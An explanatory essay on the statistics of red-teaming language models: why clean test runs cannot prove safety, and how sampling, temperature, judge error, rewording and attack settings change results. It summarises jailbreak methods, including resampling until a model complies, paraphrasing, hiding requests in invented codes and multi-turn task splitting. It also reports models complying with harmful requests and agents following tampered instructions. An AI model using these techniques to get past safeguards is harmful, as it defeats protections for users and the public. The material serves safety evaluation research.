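# What a negative red-teaming result can establish about vulnerabilities in probabilistic AI models

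## Red teaming as sampling from what a model might do

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The name comes from military war games, in which a "blue team" fought an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which friendly attackers try to break into an organisation's network, and AI developers then adopted it from them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes how testers might red-team a language model. They learn what the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, switching strategies, to make it do that. The attackers can be people or automated systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team also imitates ordinary users who trigger harmful output unintentionally. *Red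 Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has yet to agree on what an exercise should cover or how to assess one.

A negative red-teaming result is a test, or a series of tests, that found no failure. It does not prove that the model has no vulnerability. It would if the model had one fixed answer to each question and the testers had checked them all, but a language model does not work that way.

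### How a model produces a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far (the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, and whatever part of the response already exists) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 tokens or more. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

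*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. A response of 300 tokens is the outcome of 300 such draws.

The *T* in the formula is the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. Suppose a response has only two possible opening tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. The odds of refusal are then 99 to 1, and changing the temperature raises those odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 99², or 9,801 to 1, and the model begins to comply in about one in 10,000 responses. At a temperature of 2, they fall to about 10 to 1, and it begins to comply in about 9% of responses. As the temperature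 approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

The first few tokens sampled have a disproportionate effect on the response, because every later token depends on them. If a response happens to open with the first line of a fraudulent email, the second line becomes much more likely.

A single prompt has a distribution of possible responses, some of which may be harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a tester who sends the prompt once learns very little about it, because one response shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The direct way to estimate it, which *Weighted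 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes as the baseline, is to sample many responses to the same prompt and calculate the share that show the behaviour. This requires a lot of sampling when the behaviour is rare.

Testers can therefore try more prompts or sample more responses to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe that existing work mostly varies the prompts and samples only one or a few responses to each. They warn that this can create a false sense of security. For some of their prompts, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

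### What a test result depends on

A result depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, chance and the context. The context is everything else in the model's input, such as earlier turns of the conversation or a document the user has attached. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the output counts as harmful.

Judges make mistakes in both directions. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a case in which red-teaming software reported many successful attacks, but a manual check showed that most were refusals. The scoring program had matched the harmful phrase quoted in them. Such errors inflate the failure count. The opposite error is the dangerous one for a negative result, because the judge passes a harmful output and the test records no failure. Even when a judge makes no mistakes, its results depend on where the threshold for harm is set. Angell and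 colleagues used a judge that grades each output in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 could have produced more failures from the same outputs.

Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and the sampling procedure, rather than of the model alone. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

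CSET similarly describes a red-teaming result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The conditions are the prompts, context, settings, judge and model version that the testers used. The outcomes are only possible ones because another draw could have given a different result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a red team identifies no risks, this "does not imply that those risks are low", since bugs often escape detection, especially when the testers have limited access or resources. The findings also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model can use tools.

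CSET is pessimistic about what a negative result can establish, and holds that red teaming, as people currently practise it, yields no quantifiable results about a model's dangers. Kaur thinks it is possible to calculate what an evaluation does and doesn't support. The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on what "no vulnerability" means.

### Three meanings of "no vulnerability"

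Write *p*(*x*) for the elicitation probability of a prompt *x*. Someone who says that a model has no vulnerability to, say, writing fraudulent emails might be making any of these claims:

- Impossibility: no prompt and no draw ever produces the harm. In symbols, *p*(*x*) = 0 for every *x*.
- A limit on the worst prompt: *p*(*x*) stays below some threshold, perhaps 1 in 10,000, for every prompt, including the one that a clever attacker would come up with.
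- A limit on the average: the overall failure rate, which is *p*(*x*) averaged over a stated distribution of prompts such as a month of ordinary traffic, stays below a threshold.

If a failure is impossible, that limits both its average rate and its rate on the worst prompt, and a limit on the worst prompt implies the same limit on the average. Neither implication holds in reverse. If one of a million equally common prompts yields a fraudulent email half the time and the rest never do, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2 million, but an attacker who knows the bad prompt needs only two tries on average. The average may be the right figure for a developer worried about accidents in everyday use, but it is close to useless for one worried about determined attackers.

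The worst prompt is much harder to identify than the average is to estimate, because nobody can list all the prompts. Jones and colleagues instead consider the largest elicitation probability among a given number of prompts drawn from a stated distribution. This can be estimated, but it leaves out whatever an attacker might find outside that distribution.

### Why a failure settles more than a clean run

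A single harmful output, if judged correctly, disproves the claim that a model cannot produce harmful output, but no finite number of clean runs can prove that claim, because there are always more prompts to try and more outputs to sample from the prompts already tried.

Edsger Dijkstra made this observation about ordinary programs in 1969. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. One could in principle try all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication this would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box is therefore limited to what Dijkstra called "testing by sampling", which reaches a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. He concluded that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show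 their absence". *Structured programming*, a shorter paper he wrote the same month, contains the same sentence straight after the statement that demonstrating correctness by sampling is out of the question.

The remark is a slight exaggeration. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with a small finite set of inputs can be checked completely, and a passed test shows the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. Each test of Dijkstra's circuit settles one case, because a multiplication that came out right will come out right again, barring a hardware fault. A language model at ordinary temperatures may refuse a prompt once and respond differently the next time, so a clean run does not rule out failure even on the prompt it used. Dijkstra's solution was to prove a program correct from its structure instead of treating it as a black box. This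 is mostly not possible for language models for now. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the internal workings of complex models are so poorly understood that a red team often cannot tell why a successful prompt worked.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, worked out the same asymmetry for computer security. A system with no known vulnerability may be secure, or it may have one that nobody has found yet. No observation can separate the two, because calling a system secure is a claim about an open-ended future. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Neither those fifteen years nor another fifty would prove the password safe or refute a critic who insists that somebody will guess it one day.

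Herley's paper mainly argues that nobody can refute the claim that some defence is necessary, because refuting it would require a system that lacks the defence and that everyone can see is secure. The same problem affects the claim that a model has a vulnerability somewhere. One successful attack would verify it, but no failed attack counts against it. Herley's partial remedy is to state what observations would prove the claim wrong. For example, clean runs can count against the claim that a model fails on at least 1 in 200 prompts drawn from a specified collection, at a specified temperature, as scored by a specified judge.

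### Why the useful questions concern rates

Another reason not to claim that a model cannot produce a given response is that the claim is almost always false. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so at any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole response is the product of finitely many of these token probabilities, so it is also positive. A fraudulent email that fits within the permitted length therefore has a positive probability for every prompt, even an unrelated one such as a request for a pancake recipe.

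The probability of an output may be extremely small. If an email ran to 300 tokens and each had a probability of 1 in 50,000, the whole email would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴¹⁰, which is too small to worry about. But it isn't zero, even for the most carefully trained model. Because this is true however safe a model is, impossibility is a poor thing to test for.

The argument assumes untruncated sampling. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping for instance only the 50 most likely, so some responses to a given prompt have a probability of zero. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, keeping only one token at each step. A separate filter can also block some outputs. A system may therefore be unable to produce a particular output, but testing could not establish this because there are too many prompts to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different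 prompts of just ten tokens, compared with fewer than 10¹⁷ for Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ multiplications.

A very low probability of eliciting an output with one prompt does not guarantee a low probability with others. Bullwinkel and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical and experimental work, state that for any output with a non-zero probability, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that holds for a given model, a limit on the probability for the worst prompt can hold only if the prompts are restricted, at least in length. The remaining useful questions are how often the model fails, on which prompts, and under what settings.

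### The chance of missing a failure

Once the question is about a rate, a clean result has a definite probability. Call one independent attempt that can succeed or fail a trial, and let *p* be the chance that a trial exposes the failure. A single trial misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent the probabilities multiply, and the chance that *n* trials in a row all miss is

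(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 200 responses, a single run misses it 99.5% of the time, and five runs all miss it 97.5% of the time. It takes about 600 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. An imperfect judge raises the number of runs needed. If the judge recognises only half of the real failures, the rate of detected failures drops to 1 in 400, and 600 runs show no failures 22% of the time.

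These percentages give the chance that a model with a known flaw will produce a clean result, not the chance that a model with a clean result is safe. Statisticians also use the same formula in reverse to calculate an upper confidence bound from a clean result. This bound is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at a stated level of confidence.

Treating red-teaming attempts as separate samples requires them to be independent. They are not independent when an expert adapts each attempt to what the last one revealed, and Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts in one campaign count as a single trial.

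The meaning of *p* also depends on what the testers repeat. If they send one prompt 600 times, *p* is the elicitation probability of that prompt, and the result applies only to that prompt. If they draw 600 prompts at random from a stated distribution and take one response to each, *p* is the overall failure rate for that distribution. Suppose the overall rate is 1 in 200 because one prompt in every 200 always fails and the others never do. Testers who draw 600 prompts will miss the problem about 5% of the time, while testers who draw one prompt and send it 600 times will miss it 99.5% of the time, the same as if they had sent it once.

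## Why the same prompt can be refused once and answered later

Because a language model chooses its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Several researchers have measured how often this happens by sending the same prompts repeatedly.

### Repeating a request word for word

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, 20 times to each of four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 20 runs combined four temperatures, from 0 to 1, with five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

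Some of these changes come from varying the temperature. When Larsen held it at 1 and changed only the seed, the five responses still received different labels for 13% to 24% of requests. Many of the changes were mild, such as a flat refusal on one run and a heavily hedged answer on another. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, which is the share that got full compliance on some runs but not on others.

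The changes were concentrated in certain topics. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. Of the 112 requests related to copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, but that it is less clear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A single response is therefore least informative about borderline requests.

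Twenty responses are still far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They also took one response to each request under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% (one request) to 17.9% (56 requests).

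This comparison changes the temperature as well as the number of samples, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. It explains much of it, though, because the share of requests with a harmful response kept rising as samples accumulated at temperature 1. More sampling also revealed differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 samples Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.9%, ten points below Llama.

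### How many repetitions are enough

Some researchers recommend sampling only a few responses per prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew one to five responses per prompt from very small models, including one with half a billion parameters. They found more jailbreaks as they drew more responses, but the gains shrank, and they concluded that about three responses capture most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice.

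Finding fewer new failures as samples per prompt increase from three to five doesn't show that few remain. The expected share of prompts with at least one failure after *n* samples is the average, over all prompts, of 1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))ⁿ, where *p*(*x*) is the prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose 10% of prompts fail half the time, 60% fail once in 1,000 responses and 30% never fail. One sample per prompt would expose failures on about 5% of prompts, three samples on 9%, five on 10% and 10,000 on 70%. The first few samples mostly find the prompts that fail often, and the share then seems to level off until there are enough samples to find the others.

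In the October 2026 version of the study, Larsen recommends sampling one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. These numbers are meant to recover a prompt's majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five responses in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

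Matching the majority label is a sensible target for a benchmark meant to label each prompt correctly, but it is the wrong one for somebody looking for rare failures. If a model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that misses the one answer scores as accurate. If a failure occurs in 5% of responses, three samples will miss it 86% of the time.

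An attacker who can resend a request needs only one success. For the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced full compliance at least once, Larsen estimated that the median number of tries needed was two. This estimate excludes combinations where full compliance was too rare to appear in 20 runs, so it describes easy targets rather than harmful requests in general.

### Why temperature zero does not make a model repeatable

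*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tests models by repeating prompts, along with raising the temperature or making small changes to the prompt. The method, called accelerated prompt stress testing, adapts the engineering practice of exposing electronics to heat and vibration to reveal faults sooner. Broadwater also repeated prompts at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token and repetition should make no difference.

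Broadwater first drew 100 responses per prompt at each temperature from Gemma-3N-E4B, a small open model. About 5.5% of responses were failures at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7, and 7.6% at 1. These rates include gibberish as well as harmful answers. A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), defines a failure as any response that the judge does not label safe and coherent. The 5.5% rate at temperature 0 does not prove that the model was inconsistent, since a few prompts that failed every time could produce the same figure.

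Broadwater took three responses per prompt at temperature zero from four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found no failure in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. When Broadwater took 100 responses, failures appeared on prompts that had looked safe, and some prompts alternated between refusal and compliance. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 responses.

Broadwater concludes that testing with three or fewer samples systematically underestimates the risk. Such testing does undercount the prompts that can fail, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the average failure rate, because an estimate from three responses per prompt is noisier than one from 100 but no lower on average.

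Outputs can vary at temperature zero because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The scores for each token can therefore shift very slightly depending on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the shift can change which one the model picks. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

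Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different responses, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). Thinking Machines then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This kind of randomness can therefore be removed, but testers who reach a model over the internet usually can't control how the provider runs it.

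A model can word its responses to the same prompt differently and still make the same decision to refuse or comply. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the responses first diverged at around the 103rd token, and a model has usually begun to refuse or comply long before that. In Larsen's results at temperature zero, the wording also changed more often than the label. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, but the label changed for 9.2%. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, and the label changed for 5.1%.

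When a prompt is repeated at temperature zero, requests sent in quick succession may run under similar server conditions, and so with similar rounding. Broadwater warns that if repeated responses are correlated in this way, calculations that assume independence will overstate the certainty of the results.

The relevant temperature for testing is the one at which people will use the model. Even a perfectly repeatable result at temperature zero would cover only one of the model's possible responses to a prompt, and users of a product that runs at a higher temperature will see others. Testing only at a high temperature could also miss vulnerabilities. In Larsen's study, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, perhaps because more of the output was too incoherent to be a real answer.

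### How judges create failures that did not happen

Angell and colleagues, like Luo and Gowda, count a prompt as having failed if the judge flags even one of its responses. This makes their results very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, which would be an impressive record. Over 10,000 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

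1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A completely harmless model would therefore appear to fail on 63% of requests, almost exactly the figure that Angell and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B. Solving the same formula for the judge's false-alarm rate shows how often the judge would have to be wrong to produce each of their results from a model that never responded harmfully. The last column below lists these rates, assuming that false alarms are independent and equally likely for every request.

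| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy run | Requests with a harmful response, 10,000 samples | False-alarm rate that would explain the 10,000-sample result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

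These are very low error rates, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible. But the differences between the models are evidence that false alarms do not explain all the failures. If the judge were equally error-prone on every model, its false-alarm rate could not be much above 1 in 51,000, because otherwise Olmo-3-7B would have shown more failures. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would still have given a genuinely harmful response to about 68% of the requests. This estimate assumes equal error rates, but a judge might make more mistakes on one model because, for instance, that model's refusals repeat more of the request.

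Testers can reduce false alarms by having a person read the flagged responses, which are few when failures are rare. They can also count the flagged responses to each request. If the judge wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 responses, then 30 flags in 10,000 responses to the same request almost certainly have some other explanation.

The choice of judge can make a large difference even with far fewer samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2-7B to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, again with no jailbreak. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and Qwen3-30B, a larger language model following written scoring instructions, gave 50%. With only one answer per request,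 all three methods gave 0%.

The 100% figure means very little because the keyword method counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and the researchers did find incoherent answers among the responses. The 50% figure needs checking too, since a judge that scored 100 harmless answers per request and wrongly flagged 0.7% of them would report success on half the requests. One of the researchers informally checked the responses, relying on personal judgement, and found a success for about 42% of requests, which agreed well with Qwen3-30B's verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the rise from 0% reflects harmful behaviour that a single refusal had concealed and how much is an artefact of repeated sampling. If the manual estimate is roughly right, most of the rise under the Qwen3-30B judge was real.

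To test for judge error, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Discarding disputed responses also removes borderline answers that the model really did give, so the drop isn't a measure of judge error. The remaining 17.5% could still include mistakes that both judges made.

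The other check measured the judge's inconsistency using requests for which a model had given five identical responses at temperature zero, so any difference between their labels must come from the judge. Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to the identical responses for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama, but for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of the 81 label changes that Larsen recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero therefore came from the judge, not the model. The judge was running at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Judge error inflates the published figures, but it cannot plausibly account for all the changes in any of these studies.

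### Larger models and stable averages

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which can be run thousands of times with little compute. Larsen cautions that larger or closed models may behave differently. Sampling works the same way at any model size, so there is no reason to expect large models to avoid the problem, but the percentages above may not apply to them.

Few figures have been published on repeated runs of larger models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, refused in 77 of 124 runs of one experiment and complied in the other 47. A model with a settled response would produce a much less even split, but the totals alone do not show whether the variation came from chance or from any differences in how the runs were set up.

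*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a 2026 frontier model. It tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received a harmless task, along with supporting instructions and files that had been tampered with. A program checked the files and records the agent left behind for signs of a specific unsafe action. Because the program follows fixed rules, it does not introduce the random variation of a judge model.

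Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 cases three times on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, through the company's Codex coding tool, to see how much chance affected the results. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that their overall results are reasonably robust to chance.

The outcomes changed more between runs than the totals show. The 60 cases fall into six groups of ten, by type of risk. In the group on corrupted or leaked output, the attacks succeeded twice in the first run and six times in each of the other two. In the group on misplaced trust in supplied material, they succeeded five, seven and eight times. Jin and colleagues do not report how many individual cases changed. But between the first two runs, two groups gained six successes in all and three others lost six, so at least 12 of the 60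 cases must have had a different outcome, even though both runs had 25 successes. Chance may not be the only cause, because the first run was part of an earlier, larger evaluation and the service could have changed before the repeats.

The total number of successful attacks can stay steady even when many individual outcomes change. If each of the 60 attacks had an independent 44% chance of success on every run, about 30 would change outcome from one run to the next. Most of those changes would cancel out, and the total would typically land within about four of its average. The total would also be steady if every attack had a fixed outcome, so a stable average is compatible with almost any degree of instability in the individual prompts.

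One response to each of many prompts works well for estimating an overall failure rate, and the stable totals in *SkillSafetyBench* are reassuring. One response per prompt is much less useful for deciding which prompts are safe. If OpenAI had fixed only the 25 cases in which the attack succeeded on the first run, it would have missed at least six others in which the attack succeeded on the second.

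## Why a clean result in one context may not carry over to another

A model in use mostly receives prompts that no tester sent, however often testers repeat their own. Real conversations may also be longer than the tests or in another language, and they often pass through software that the testers did not have.

Kaur describes the problem in terms of two distributions. Let *Q* be the distribution from which the testers draw their prompts and *P* the distribution of prompts in use. If *p*(*x*) is again the elicitation probability of a prompt *x*, the overall failure rates are

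*F*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *p*(*x*)  and  *F*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

A clean run on prompts from *Q* is evidence that *F*(*Q*) is low, but it sets no limit on *F*(*P*) without an assumption linking the two distributions. Kaur gives a counterexample in which a model always fails on prompts in some region *A* and never fails outside it. *F*(*Q*) and *F*(*P*) then equal *Q*(*A*) and *P*(*A*), and prompts in *A* can be extremely rare in testing but extremely common in use.

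For example, a model might fail whenever the user attaches a long file. If only one test prompt in 100,000 has such a file, testers who draw 1,000 prompts have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. But if users of the finished product attach one to 90% of their requests, the model will fail on those 90%. Drawing more prompts from *Q* gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on *Q*, not of the failure rate in use.

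If no prompt is more than *K* times as common in use as in testing, *F*(*P*) is at most *K* times *F*(*Q*). When *K* is 10, for example, a limit of 0.5% in testing becomes a limit of 5% in use. In the attached-files example, *K* is 90,000, so the limit is useless. In practice, users send many prompts that a test distribution would never produce, which makes *K* infinite. Testers can avoid this problem by grouping prompts into kinds and comparing how common each kind is in testing and in use, but they must then assume that the model treats prompts of the same kind alike.

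### How test prompts differ from ordinary ones

Kaur measured how similar the harmful requests in AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400) are to 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first measure used shared words and phrases, and the second used a neural network's representation of each sentence's meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had average similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 on the two measures, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real messages.

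This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most people ask for other things. It matters for a developer who wants to cite a clean benchmark result as evidence about everyday use. But it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, and Kaur doesn't claim that it does. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

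Similarity of text is also only a proxy for similarity in failure rates, which is what testers need to know. The elicitation probability can differ greatly between nearly identical prompts and be the same for very different ones.

### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues measured how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases resembled the ways ordinary users might ask for the same thing, and were not attacks. The researchers estimated the elicitation probability of every version using importance sampling, which samples from a distribution in which harmful responses are common and then reweights the results.

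Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

These figures compare the original with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is also likely to be too high by chance. Angell and colleagues checked for this by sampling directly from the model with the highest-estimate paraphrases, and harmful responses appeared about as often as predicted. The models were small, did not reason before answering and received only one message at a time, so the size of the effect may differ in current frontier models.

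Testers who sent Phi-4 the original request 10,000 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful response. Spreading fewer samples over several wordings would work much better. With ten responses to each of the 26 versions, testers would have an 88% chance of seeing a harmful response to the worst paraphrase, whereas 260 responses to the original would almost certainly include nothing harmful.

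### Trying one version of an attack

Attacks have versions too. An automated attack might have settings for the number of rounds, the instructions that the attacking model follows and the number of examples in the prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to the common practice of reporting the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests on which the attack works, for only one or a few combinations of settings. They propose two additional measures:

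- The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the best success rate minus the mean success rate across all tested configurations, divided by the best. It is 0 if every configuration works equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work.
- Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested configuration succeeds.

They tried both on 100 requests from HarmBench. In an attack called PAIR, one model writes a prompt and revises it after each response from the target. They tested nine configurations of PAIR, combining three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds. Against Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure was (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. With three rounds, 88% of requests succeeded under at least one of the three sets of instructions.

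Maple and colleagues take the rise from 69% to 88% as a sign that different instructions work on different requests. The rise could also come from having three tries. The three configurations had individual success rates of 53%, 55% and 69% at three rounds. If each had succeeded or failed independently on every request, together they would have reached 93%. Running the best configuration three times would help separate the two explanations.

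The settings clearly matter in their other experiment, which tested bijection learning, an attack that hides a request in an invented code. They tried six values for each of two settings, or 36 configurations, and collected one response to each request in each.

| Target model | Best configuration | Mean of 36 | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
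| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Twenty-four of the 36 configurations never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. A tester could have run all 24 on all 100 requests, making 2,400 attempts, and reported that the attack does not work on this model. The other 12 configurations together succeeded on 43 of the same requests. The same 24 configurations also never succeeded against Qwen3-0.6B, while the other 12 together succeeded on 85% of requests (the Union Coverage).

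Both measures depend on which configurations the testers include. Adding useless configurations raises the Variant Sensitivity Measure even though the model hasn't changed, and adding any that work on new requests raises Union Coverage. Neither measure shows what an untested configuration would do. They still help with interpreting a negative result, because testers have to list what they tried in order to report them.

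### Conversations, languages and surrounding software

CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, and compared choosing tools to hiring a team to break into a bank. If the bank gives the team lockpicks, it will learn about its locks, but not whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault. Most of the tools that ran tests sent a fixed series of prompts, which may miss failures that develop over a conversation.

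*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for AI agents. The paper's system, STING, plays a user with an innocent-looking reason for asking, splits a harmful task into steps and adapts its messages to the agent's responses. The paper compares STING with sending the whole task in a single prompt, and with X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn attack designed for chatbots. The scores below, out of 100, reflect how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, averaged over 176 English prompts. STING and X-Teaming could each try up to five strategies per prompt.

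| Agent's model | Single prompt | STING | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 2.2 |

STING drew more harmful work from every model than a single prompt did, though for Gemini 3 Flash the difference was well within the margin of error. Longer conversations don't account for all of the gain, because Talokar and colleagues counted the best score from several strategies. X-Teaming also held long conversations, but it did worse than a single prompt. Testers who used only X-Teaming would have found Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost clean, with a score of 2.2, even though a single prompt scored 16.0. An attack may therefore fail because it was the wrong one for that system.

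Earlier studies found chatbots easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, but Talokar and colleagues found no consistent effect of language when they repeated their tests in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Compared with English, each new strategy was more likely to succeed against Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and less likely to succeed against Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu. For GPT-5.1 there was no clear difference in any language. Qwen3-Next's apparent safety in Hindi and Telugu seems to come mostly from mistakes in using the tools, which left the harmful task unfinished. No standard correction would turn an English result into a Telugu one, so testers have to run the test in each language that matters.

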